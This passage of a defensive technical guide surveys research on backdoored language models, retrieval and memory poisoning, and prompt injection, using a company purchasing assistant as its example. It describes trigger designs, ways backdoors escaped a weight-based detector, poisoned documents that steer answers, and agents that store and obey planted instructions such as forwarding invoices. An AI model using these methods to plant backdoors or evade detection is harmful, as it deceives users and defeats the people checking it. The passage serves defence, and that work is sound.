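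Standard benchmarks are also poor at revealing hidden triggers. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and average accuracy on four common benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of that of comparable clean models. Scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, changed by up to 10%, rising for some backdoors and falling for others. A tester would need a matching clean model to notice these changes, and someone who has just downloaded a model rarely has one.

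### Kinds of trigger

Backdoor research began with image classifiers, where the trigger could be as simple as a sticker on a road sign. Attackers have many more options for triggers in text, and their choice determines what a defender can look for.

A rare word or random string is the easiest trigger to control and the easiest to spot. The well-known filter ONION deletes words that make a sentence look improbable. In tests by Kim and Lee (*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, 2026), ONION cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger on a 7-billion-parameter model from 83.5% to 29.4%. When the trigger was a sentence structure made of ordinary words, the rate fell only from 96.3% to 86.6%.

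Backdoored models often respond to more than the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words could also set off the backdoors tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This helps defenders a little, because they may be able to expose a backdoor without finding the exact trigger.

Triggers made of ordinary phrases are harder to find, and honest users can set them off by accident. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, poisoned 2% of the training examples that asked for a short summary. When a request began with an innocuous phrase such as "Tell me seriously", the poisoned models wrote summaries of legal cases 6.2 to 7.3 times as long as normal. The summaries were accurate, so the only harm was a higher bill. In another version the trigger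 was the word "Briefly", and the poisoned models also gave long answers to requests that used many of its synonyms instead. Clean models did this too, but much less.

Triggers based on writing style or topic have no particular word for a filter to catch. Hughes and colleagues trained models to speak badly of one famous person whenever that person came up. They consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection, because a defender who doesn't already suspect the target has nothing to search for. However, topic triggers can also respond to related subjects. A model trained to react to various ways of naming Joe Biden also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, found topic triggers generally better than word triggers at making a model negative about a subject,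 but neither kind worked well for making it positive.

Attackers can also split a trigger into parts. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that places trigger words in different components of the prompt and activates only when all of them are present, which makes accidental discovery much less likely. Other attacks spread the parts over several turns of a conversation, or use the turn number as the trigger. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) lists gradual build-up as a separate type.

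In one of these designs, the user's messages contain no trigger. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, trained models to drop their safety rules if the word "dormant" appeared in one of their own earlier answers. The attacker asks an innocent question about a topic such as volcanoes, waits for the model to use the word, and then makes the harmful request. Filters that inspect only the user's messages miss the trigger, so a filter on the example assistant would have to check the whole conversation, including the assistant's own replies to suppliers. With 5% of the training examples poisoned, the attack succeeded in 84% to 100% of conversations in which the model had said the word. But the innocent question produced the word only 22% to 60% of the time, so by multiplication the whole attack worked in roughly 22% to 56% of attempts. An attacker who fails may be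 able to try again.

### Many triggers in one robot

One model can respond to many separate triggers. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University showed this with household robots in *MuTRAP* (2025), a paper accepted for the 2026 IROS robotics conference. They attacked language models that turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of actions. They left the main model unchanged and put the backdoor in a soft prompt, a short sequence of trained numbers placed before the user's text to adapt a general model to a particular job.

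The team tested seven models, from GPT-2 Large to models with 8 billion parameters, using two triggers for each. Attack success scores ranged from 97.3% to 100%, and the models almost never produced malicious steps without a trigger. The scores include partial credit, so a plan with only the first two of the three malicious steps (find a knife, grab it, cut a hand) would score two-thirds. The team also ran an attack on a real robot arm, using a toy knife and a toy hand.

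In GPT-2 Large, even the weakest trigger scored 97.5% in a set of 10 and 98.1% in a set of 20. This depended on choosing the triggers by optimisation. With rare words from earlier papers, plus random ones to make up the number, the weakest trigger scored about 85% and the backdoor became conspicuous. With 10 such triggers, words that weren't triggers set off the malicious plan up to 71.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the optimised set. A tester typing random words would find the unoptimised backdoor in minutes but could easily miss the optimised one.

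After the attack, all five models tested had slightly higher average performance on six simulated household tasks, but results on individual tasks changed much more. For example, one model's success rate fell from 96.9% to 61.5% at working on a computer and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% at watching television. Someone who compared the model with a clean copy might have become suspicious.

*MuTRAP* suggests defences but doesn't test any. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, describes a checker in which a second language model reads each plan before the robot acts on it and judges whether the plan is malicious. The checker doesn't examine the robot's own model. The team tested the checker on household plans into which they had inserted harmful behaviour, such as pouring detergent into a coffee maker, sometimes scattering the harmful steps among innocent ones.

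When the judge read the whole plan at once, at least 90% of the plans it flagged were malicious with each of the six models tested. The share of malicious plans it caught ranged from 50.7% with Phi-4 to 95.5% with Grok-3-mini, and model size didn't explain the difference. The full PROTEA method removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room and judges one action at a time while keeping track of what has changed. This helped the weaker judges but made the stronger ones flag more harmless plans. Grok-3-mini caught about as many malicious plans as before, but the share of its flagged plans that were malicious fell from 92.9% to 68.9%. All the judges had the most trouble with lost valuables, such as keys thrown in the bin, because every step looks like tidying up.

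The team wrote the harmful plans for this test by hand, and nobody has yet reported how many of the plans from *MuTRAP* the checker would stop. The checker's advantage is that people can use it without knowing the trigger, or even whether there is one. For the example assistant, the equivalent would be a check on each payment draft and outgoing email, though a payment to the wrong account is more like the example of the keys in the bin than the example of the cut hand.

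### Searching for the trigger

Trigger reconstruction is an attempt to work backwards from a model to the input that sets off its bad behaviour. The most obvious version changes an input token by token, guided by the model's gradients, until the behaviour appears. Hughes and colleagues tried three methods of this kind, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches kept finding strings that would jailbreak any similar model, backdoored or not.

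A simpler method worked better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to some 150 prompts, which produced about 3.6 million answers per model, and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17. However, the team had included the planted trigger among the candidates, so the experiment shows how often a defender would recognise the trigger after trying it, and a defender who never tries the right phrase won't do as well. In some models, so many random tokens produced bad behaviour that the trigger didn't stand out. The team reasonably treats a model that is so easy to break as suspicious in itself.

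Innocent words can also be mistaken for triggers. If a backdoor makes a model classify bad product reviews as good, words like "fabulous" top the list of suspected triggers simply because of what they mean. Li and colleagues describe a method that discounts the effect of ordinary meaning, which moved the real trigger, "seriously", from 830th place to second.

In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner that looks for triggers in the text a model has memorised from its training data, which may include poisoned examples. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner extracts this text, picks out suspicious fragments, and scores each one by the unusual patterns that triggers cause in a model's attention and outputs. It then returns a ranked list. The scanner needs no extra training and no knowledge of the backdoor, but it does need the model's files, so it can't check a model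 that a company only rents. Khilar reports that the method found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

Those backdoors suited the scanner. Hughes and colleagues point out that it assumes the trigger is one fixed phrase and does not extend to triggers that move around or come in pieces. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model that reacted to people obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor. This suggests that a trigger consisting of a tone and a topic leaves much less to extract than a fixed string, though the paper did not test the complete scanner.

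The method in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) needs even less access to the model. They give the model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, feed the answer back in as the next prompt, and repeat for up to ten steps. The conversation drifts, and in a backdoored model it sometimes reaches a trigger. They found the backdoor in five of six backdoored models, and 92.0% of alarms were correct. A single starting prompt exposed a backdoor only 19.2% of the time, so they used twenty. If every prompt had an independent 19.2% chance, at least one of the twenty would succeed about 98.6% of the time. They still missed the backdoor in the sixth model, presumably because each prompt was much less likely than average to expose it. Stopping after four steps used 60% fewer queries, found the same five backdoors and gave no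 false alarms.

Another approach monitors a model in use for answers with unusually high confidence, on the theory that triggers produce such answers. *BackFlush* (2026) argues that this becomes impractical when the vocabulary is large or one trigger can cause several malicious behaviours, and that most such methods assume an explicit, narrow trigger.

### Scanning the weights and activations

A defender who has a trusted earlier version of the model can look at what changed. Khilar's method does this without running the suspect model. Let ΔW be the difference between a table of parameters in the suspect model and the same table in the trusted one, and let x(k) be the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches that part of the model. The size of the change for that token is

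σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

averaged over the tables at that point. A large σ(k) means that fine-tuning strongly changed how the model processes token k. By itself this reveals almost nothing, since all fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes at least five clean versions and computes

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

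where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and the standard deviation of the score for that token among the clean versions. The token with the highest z anywhere in the early layers is the suspect. For the model with the capital cities, that token was "ledger".

The method named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then tested two ways to evade it. The first left the early layers out of the training, filled them with random noise of a plausible size, and put the backdoor deeper in the model. It escaped detection all eight times. The second added the detector's own formula to the training loss as a penalty, and escaped detection at every penalty strength tried. The backdoor worked as well as ever in both cases. All these tests used models of about half a billion parameters or fewer. Khilar cites other work in which a detector that examines the weights was perfect at 1.5 billion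 parameters but not much better than guessing at 7 billion.

Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing an input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language when a prompt contained a trigger. Some features separated triggered from normal prompts almost perfectly. Suppressing those features didn't necessarily stop the language switch, though suppressing certain others could. The researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it. Someone checking an unfamiliar model can't make that comparison, so the technique is more useful for investigating a suspected trigger than for finding one.

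### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders can't reliably find triggers, and further training may not remove a backdoor either. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence of this. Its models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The standard safety training of the time failed to remove this behaviour.

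Later work is more encouraging, although ordinary training on clean data remains unreliable. Kim and Lee fine-tuned a backdoored model on 128 clean examples, which barely affected a rare-word trigger (83.5% to 80.3%) but nearly eliminated one based on the writing style of another AI model (83.5% to 1.8%). Two newer methods, in which the defender plants a backdoor of their own, work much better.

Kim and Lee call their method defensive poisoning. While training on data that may be poisoned, the defender adds four triggers of their own, each in 1% of the examples and each paired with a string of random words. The model learns both the attacker's backdoor and the defender's, and Kim and Lee argue that it represents the two similarly. A second round of training, on 128 clean examples with and without the defender's triggers, rewards normal answers and penalises the random words. This should break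 the attacker's backdoor along with the defender's. On two models taught to be abusive, attack success fell from 49–96% to under 1% for all four kinds of trigger. However, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, had a clean accuracy of only 77% to 81% after the repair, compared with 90% for an unpoisoned version. The method also requires control of the original fine-tuning, so the company can use it on its purchase records but not on the model it downloaded.

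Iwahana and colleagues offer a version for finished models, the dummy backdoor. They first measured how much a trigger changes a model's activations h, averaged over many inputs:

TAC(t) = average of [h(g(x, t)) − h(x)]

In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type changed the activations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 (1 means identical directions). Triggers of different types often reached 0.6 to 0.8 if both backdoors had the same purpose. So the defender uses about 200 examples to plant a backdoor with a known trigger and the suspected purpose, then trains the model on another 200 to answer normally when that trigger appears. This training should remove the unknown backdoor too, because it relies on much the same activation changes.

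These are the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests:

| Unknown trigger | No repair | Training on refusals | Reducing numerical precision | BEEAR (an earlier repair method) | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 82.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
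| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 68.7% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

BEEAR achieved its 8.1% but badly damaged the model, whose helpfulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. The dummy method slightly raised that score. Mistral-7B lost about half a point with each trigger, so Iwahana and colleagues are a little generous in saying that the method preserved usefulness across model families.

The method's main weakness is that the defender has to guess what the backdoor does. A dummy that made the model insult people did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues also didn't test the method against an attacker who knew about it and built a backdoor that changes the activations in a different direction. Khilar's results give good reason to expect that such an attacker would do better.

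Cutting out parts of the model is riskier. Hughes and colleagues found that removing half the attention heads, or half of another type of layer, weakened one kind of backdoor by roughly half or more, but also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. When they removed 90% of a model with a different backdoor, one that made its answers hostile, the backdoor grew stronger and the model became useless at everything else.

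### Backdoors that no test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable by any efficient test, meaning one whose running time stays manageable as the network grows. Khilar summarises this line of work in cryptography, which began when Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant such a backdoor in certain simple two-layer networks. No efficient test can tell the backdoored network from a clean one, even with access to all its parameters. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems of the kind used in cryptography are hard to solve. Later work extends the result to some image models and shows that, for one class of deeper networks, even a tester with unlimited computing power can't detect the backdoor.

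All these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the parameters directly, so they don't cover one who can only slip poisoned examples into someone else's training data. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this second attacker is more limited, because ordinary training must be able to learn the backdoor from examples, and a defender with the parameters can in principle reconstruct anything that can be learned that way. Khilar's 14 successes fit this argument, but the failures show that being able to reconstruct a backdoor in principle can be far from having a working detector.

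Tests have some chance of finding a backdoor that an outsider planted through an honest developer's training data. A clean test result is weak evidence of safety if the developer is the attacker, or if someone skilled altered the model file afterwards. A company choosing a model therefore has to trust the developer and anyone else who could have altered the file.

### Accepting a downloaded model

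The model's source therefore matters more than any scan. The purchasing company should get its model from the original developer, note the exact version, and compare the file's hash with one the developer publishes. Many people download copies that strangers have compressed or converted to run on cheaper machines. The company should do any conversion itself, and it shouldn't expect compression to remove a backdoor, since reduced precision helped little in the table above. The same rules apply to small add-on files. In *MuTRAP*, the main model was clean and the soft prompt carried the whole backdoor, so checking the main model's hash would have missed it.

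A model's files can be dangerous even before the model runs. A file in Python's pickle format, long a common way to save models, can run any code its author chose when someone opens it. The safetensors format holds only numbers and a short description, so the company should require it. Some models also come with Python scripts, which loading software will run if the user allows it. The company should refuse these scripts or have a programmer read them. Someone should also read the chat template, a small text file that arranges the system prompt and messages into the model's input, because an altered template can insert instructions that no scan of the parameters would reveal. The company should first load the model on an isolated machine with no network connection, passwords or company data.

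The company next tests the model on the same machine, using imitation mail and payment tools that record what the model tries to do. The tools are necessary because a backdoor may show up only in the model's actions. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) covers backdoors that send data out through an agent's tools, which a test limited to the model's answers could miss. The company can also run a scanner like Microsoft's and a few hundred self-feeding loops, both of which take fairly little computation.

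The company can also use its knowledge of its own business to run a test that no outside laboratory could. Staff take 50 invoices that the assistant ought to reject and swap in the name of each of, say, 400 suppliers, which makes 20,000 runs. They then do the same with the payment terms, file names, languages and stock phrases that appear in real correspondence. If the decision changes when only the supplier's name has changed, someone should find out why. This test may well find a trigger made of ordinary business language, though it won't find a random string. Triggers in ordinary language are more dangerous here because the company's own staff and suppliers would set them off without help from the attacker.

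If the tests find something suspicious, it is sensible to choose another model. Repair makes sense only if no good alternative exists, or as an extra precaution on a model that has passed. To repair a model, the company would plant dummy backdoors for the behaviour it fears most, such as approving bad invoices or mailing out price lists, and then remove them. Nobody has published results for backdoors of that kind. The repair also changes the model, so the company must then rerun all the tests.

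Fine-tuning on the purchase records creates a new model that needs its own check, which the company is better equipped to run. It has the downloaded model as a reference and can fine-tune five clean versions on records that staff have checked by hand, which is everything Khilar's method requires. If the method works on a model of this size, the scan could show whether the purchase records introduced a trigger. It can't detect a backdoor that came with the download, because the downloaded and fine-tuned models would both contain it and subtracting one from the other would cancel it out.

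## Guarding what the system looks up and remembers

A clean model fine-tuned on clean records can still give a wrong answer if the system retrieves a poisoned document. The attacker doesn't need to retrain anything, and the attack can work as soon as the system indexes the document.

### How a planted document reaches the answer

Retrieval starts before anyone asks a question. Software splits every document into passages, often a few hundred words long. A small model called an encoder converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts about similar things, and the software stores these lists in an index. When an employee asks a question Q, the encoder converts that too, and the system scores each passage T by

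S(Q, T) = sim(f(Q), f(T))

where f is the encoder and sim measures how close two lists are. The k passages with the highest scores, often five, go into the model's input along with the question. A web search ranks pages differently, but it also ends with a handful of texts in the input.

A planted document must score high enough to be among the k passages retrieved, and it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Its comparisons on one set of questions show why an attacker needs both. When the planted texts were only copies of the question, the system retrieved them every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer to just 3% of questions. False statements written without regard to retrieval filled about half of the five places and succeeded 69% of the time. Texts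 that met both conditions succeeded 97% of the time.

That took five planted texts per question in a store of 2.7 million. Across eight language models, including GPT-4, and three stores of up to 8.8 million texts, an attacker who could see neither the store nor the model succeeded 88% to 99% of the time. The size of the store hardly matters, because passages about other subjects don't rank high enough to be retrieved. The share of retrieved texts that the attacker planted matters much more. Zou and colleagues planted as many texts as the system retrieved, so the model often saw nothing else, and success fell when the system retrieved more.

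Those models are long out of date, and the attacker knew the exact question in advance. In *MIRAGE* (2025), the attacker has to guess what people will ask, plants a single document, and knows nothing about the system's internals, yet current defences were still largely ineffective against the attack. Guessing is easy in purchasing, because somebody will eventually ask who sells replacement pumps.

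### What filters catch and what they cost

The obvious defence is a filter that examines the retrieved passages before the model answers. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested several such filters on open-weight models from 2024. Without a filter, planting one passage among the five retrieved raised the number of answers containing the attacker's claim from 17 to 60 out of 100, and planting all five raised it to 96. A model with 70 billion parameters did hardly better than one with 8 billion, giving 57 such answers with one planted passage and 95 with five.

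One detector looks for an unusual gap in the retrieval scores. It stopped 59 of the 60 bad answers when the attacker planted one passage, but none of the 96 when the attacker planted five. This is probably because a single planted passage scores well above the genuine ones, while five planted passages get similar scores and leave no gap. On a second set of questions, the detector stopped only 32 of 64 bad answers even with one planted passage.

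Counting every answer that contains the claim overstates the danger, because an answer may repeat the claim only to reject it. When Dahal and Xiong had another model judge whether each answer endorsed the claim, the 60 fell to 35. By this measure, the best defence was TrustRAG, which cut the 35 to 11. It removes suspicious passages and has the model resolve contradictions using what it learned in training. The simplest defence, an instruction to be careful about unreliable evidence, raised the 35 to 61. The purchasing company shouldn't expect TrustRAG to work as well for it, because a model's training may cover who wrote a famous novel but not the price a supplier quoted last Tuesday.

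Published results also tend to overstate how well these filters work, because the planted text in many tests contains the exact question, which makes it easy to spot. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found this in at least 8 of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed. When they deleted the question from the passages in *PoisonedRAG* and changed nothing else, the system still retrieved 93% of the passages, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%.

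Twelve of the 21 gave no false-alarm rate for the filter as people would use it, and false alarms can make a filter unusable. In tests by Kumar and Sahaym, a filter that looks for contradictions between passages wrongly rejected 42% of clean documents and took 7.3 seconds per question without a graphics processor. A filter for improbable text wrongly rejected only 0.3%, but it missed all the passages from *PoisonedRAG*, which are in fluent English. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) summarises a benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defences in which combinations of defences beat single ones but still left some risk.

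### How memory makes one message last

Besides their short-term memory of the current session, many agents have a long-term memory where they save notes as they work. They search these notes in later sessions, much as they would search documents. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that agents retrieve the notes without verifying where they came from. A sentence from a stranger's email can therefore reappear in a later session looking like something the user told the assistant.

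The planted note may be a falsehood, such as a brand preference the user never expressed, or it may be a standing command. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that makes it look as if the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that follows the email may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the instruction as a preference and leak every later invoice too, long after the email has left its input.

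To measure this, they altered one tool result in the first session of a series of 3 to 35 sessions, then had the agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, do ordinary tasks. The agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of the series, depending on which of five memory systems it used. When another model refined the planted wording for each memory system, the range rose to 30% to 71%. In longer series of up to 60 sessions, the effect usually faded, but with the memory system Letta, the agent still followed the planted text in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

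The effect lasts because the original note stays in the store and the agent adds its own records of acting on it. After forwarding an invoice, for example, the agent may record that it did so and later treat that record as a precedent. Deleting only the original note leaves these records in place.

An attack can also seem to fail and then work later. With the refined wording and a memory system called Mem0, the agent did what the attacker wanted in only 10% of the sessions in which it first read the text, but did so later in 40% of the series. A test that ends with the first session would miss most of the successes.

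The attack was weaker when the memory already held about 50 genuine conversations, because the planted note had more competition. The agent then followed the note in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But with a system called Memora, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 45% of the series.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested how readily different models save a false memory about the user after reading a doctored document. They also tried a hardened system prompt, which another model had refined to make the assistant refuse such memories, and then let the attacker adapt to it. These are their results for five models that write their own memories:

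| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false instruction about actions | Acted on such an instruction when a related request brought it back | Saved a false preference or belief despite the hardened prompt | Same, after the attacker adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
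| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% | 6.2% | 64.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved false instructions about actions, but when one was in its memory, the model followed it more than half the time. Planted memories had much less effect on unrelated requests, which seldom led the memory system to retrieve them. The team also took some attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried them by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, where 24 of 25 succeeded on each site.

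The hardened prompt worked better than the failure of the cautious instruction in document retrieval would suggest, perhaps partly because the model's decision is simpler. It can refuse all requests in outside documents to save something to memory, without working out whether the documents are true.

### Sellers, pranksters and propagandists

Agencies in China already sell the service of planting content to steer chatbots' recommendations, a trade known as generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) ("The information contest behind an AI recommendation") describes agencies, exposed that March, that mass-produced fake reviews and fictitious experts for chatbots to find. A nonexistent smart wristband ended up in AI recommendation lists.

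An agency selling this service picks the chatbots and questions that matter to a client, then asks those questions before and after publishing suitable material. If the brand appears only in the second set of answers, the agency has largely done what it was hired to do. Many clients are small brands that a chatbot would otherwise be unlikely to mention. An engineer at a Chinese state research institute told Beijing Youth Daily that a model is more likely to present a claim as a consensus if many apparently separate sources repeat it in a tidy format.

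Some of this is ordinary marketing. In *数据攻防战里的矛与盾* ("Spear and shield in the data war"), a law professor interviewed by 张 and 王 (2026) for China Youth Daily puts the legal boundary at technical interference that makes an AI produce false information. China now also has voluntary standards for the trade. According to Pentzek (2026), in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, they cover manipulation as well as how agencies measure visibility, write contracts and set prices.

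Planted content works better on some subjects than others. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports on researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect. The posts about the invented concept probably worked because nobody else had written about it.

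Pranksters have got a false claim into an AI search summary even on a subject that many other sources covered. In AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), published on 19 August, Gray describes coordinated posts claiming that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after the vice president bit him. One post gave the vice president's age as 205. For a time, people who asked DuckDuckGo got an AI summary stating that Trump was dead. The group behind such posts had 46,000 followers on Reddit, which took no action because it considered the posts obvious satire. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) describes the wider movement's aim as spoiling the training of future models, but this false report was about a new event, so it almost certainly reached the summary through search rather than training.

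Researchers disagree about whether states are succeeding at this. The debate centres on the Pravda network, whose articles also turn up in web archives used for training. The network has about 150 sites and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and The Decoder notes that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. If hardly anyone reads the sites, they may be meant for machines. A February 2025 report by the American Sunlight Project, quoted in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), calls this "LLM grooming". In March 2025 the company NewsGuard questioned ten chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread, and about a third of the answers repeated the false claims.

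*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence of grooming. Working from Manchester and Bern, the researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a summary by UTS (2025), an Australian university. The researchers blame data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mostly propaganda.

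Both studies were small and tested chatbots that newer ones have since replaced. NewsGuard also based its questions on stories the network itself had spread, some of which reputable outlets may never have covered, so its questions were probably more likely to fall into data voids.

Earlier research cited in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) suggests that hostile states may target data voids on purpose. Lawfare distinguishes propaganda that seeps into search results from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. Attackers can also create a data void. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes an attacker who invents a conspiracy theory, spreads it in forums and urges people to do their own research, so that they ask a chatbot about something only the attacker has written about. The Pravda network is therefore plausibly trying to groom AI systems, though data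 voids better explain when it succeeds.

The second explanation is more useful to a defender because it shows which questions are risky, including most questions about a small pump supplier.

### A false supplier record in the document store

Suppose a firm emails the purchasing company a PDF laid out like an internal supplier record. The PDF lists the firm as an approved supplier, with a safety certificate the firm doesn't hold and prices 15% below everyone else's. The filing system saves the PDF in the document store. A command filter lets it through because it contains no command. When someone asks where to buy forty pumps, the PDF ranks near the top of the results.

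Limiting who can write to the store is the best protection. The filing system should put outside attachments in a separate collection that the assistant doesn't search, and a named person in purchasing should decide which documents to move across. That person would probably notice that a supplier had approved itself. Reviewing documents takes time and delays their use. If 200 attachments arrive each week and each takes two minutes, the review takes nearly seven hours a week, so the company may prefer to review only documents that mention approval, certificates, prices or bank details, and leave the rest unsearchable. The company can't review the web, but it can restrict the assistant to a list of permitted sites, although the assistant will then miss some new suppliers.

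The next step is to rank sources. Approved status and bank details belong in a supplier database that only authorised staff can edit, and ordinary software should look them up there by supplier number, so that it never uses the false record. For everything else, the software can label each passage with its author and date, and rank contracts the company has signed above documents suppliers have sent. Kumar and Sahaym found no published defence that keeps a trust score for each source and updates it from feedback, so the company would have to build its own. Ranking by source puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, and it doesn't help if an attacker has taken over a trusted supplier's mailbox.

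The company should also allow only one passage per outside author among the five. Otherwise the firm could fill every place with versions of its own record. One planted passage is often enough to sway a model, but this limit at least restores the conditions under which the score-gap detector stopped 59 of 60 bad answers instead of none. The drawback is that a long, honest catalogue can also contribute only one passage.

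For prices and certificates, the assistant should require agreement between independent sources. It could check the certificate number against the issuing body's own register and compare the price with quotes from other suppliers. Agreement among the retrieved passages themselves is much weaker evidence. Dahal and Xiong tested a method that answers from separate passages and combines the results. With five planted passages, 57% to 71% of its answers still supported the attacker's claim. On questions with no planted text, the method lost 17 of 73 previously correct answers in one dataset and 5 of 64 in the other. These counts exclude the many cases in which the judging model gave no clear verdict. Staff should expect the assistant to reply fairly often that it can't confirm something.

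The example assistant has no long-term memory yet, and the simplest protection is to keep it that way. Attacks in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* succeeded about half the time on average, and more often against agents that read and wrote memory more freely. If the company adds a memory, the assistant should ask the user before saving anything from a session where it has read outside text. Otherwise the false record could turn into a note that the company prefers this supplier, and the note would remain after the record was deleted. The hardened prompt that Pulipaka and colleagues tested is worth adding because it didn't stop users from saving genuine memories, but it can't be the only protection, given the results for Kimi K2.6.

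Each note should carry its source, an expiry date perhaps 90 days away, and a list of the older notes that were in the assistant's input when it wrote the new one. With that list, someone who finds a planted note can also find its copies. Expiry deletes useful notes along with bad ones, so staff will occasionally have to repeat themselves. People who see too many confirmation requests will also start approving them without reading them.

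Finally, every recommendation should cite its documents in a form that an employee can check. "PDF emailed by the supplier on 3 March, not reviewed" would give the buyer a reason to open the document, whereas "Supplier record" makes the false document sound official. Even good citations take time to check, and a buyer who followed up the recommendation of the imaginary wristband might have found plenty of favourable reviews, all of them planted. For a large order, the buyer should therefore confirm at least one important fact outside the store and the web search, by telephoning the certifying body on a number that didn't come from the supplier.

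If the buyer discovers that the record is false, someone has to delete the PDF and remove its passages from the index. They also have to use the saved citations to find every answer that relied on the record, warn the employees who received those answers, and keep the answers and any resulting orders out of the next round of fine-tuning.

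## Handling commands hidden in content

The false supplier record contained only claims, so it could mislead a buyer but couldn't make the assistant do anything. If the record had also contained an instruction, such as to email a rival's price list to the sender, the assistant might have followed it. Such an instruction can work because the model receives its operator's words and a stranger's words as one sequence of tokens.

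### Why a model can follow the wrong text

Suppose a model receives this input:

*Summarise this note. List the colours. The door is red and the wall is blue.*

The operator may have written only the first sentence, so that the other two are the note and the model should summarise them. Or the operator may have written the first two sentences, and the model should pick out red and blue. These are two different pairs of instruction and data, (I₁, D₁) and (I₂, D₂), but joining each pair gives the same string. The model receives only the string, so it can't work out which pair produced it. It can guess from what people usually write, but an attacker can choose words that make the wrong guess more likely.

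Labels don't settle the matter if they are ordinary text. Here the operator has labelled the notes:

*Summarise each note. NOTE STARTS Buy milk. NOTE ENDS Answer in French. NOTE STARTS Buy eggs. NOTE ENDS*

The operator may have sent two notes and want the answer in French, or may have sent one note whose author typed the two labels in the middle along with the request for French. The string is again the same in both cases.

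Software can prevent forged labels by removing the label words from the note or by choosing a new random label each time. Most chat models also have reserved tokens that mark the system prompt, the user's message and tool results, and properly written software never lets outside text produce them. The input then records who supplied each part, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the parts differently. The model processes tokens inside and outside the labels with the same computation, and any of them can affect what it writes next. How much the labels affect the output depends on the model's training.

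### Why the database fix doesn't carry over

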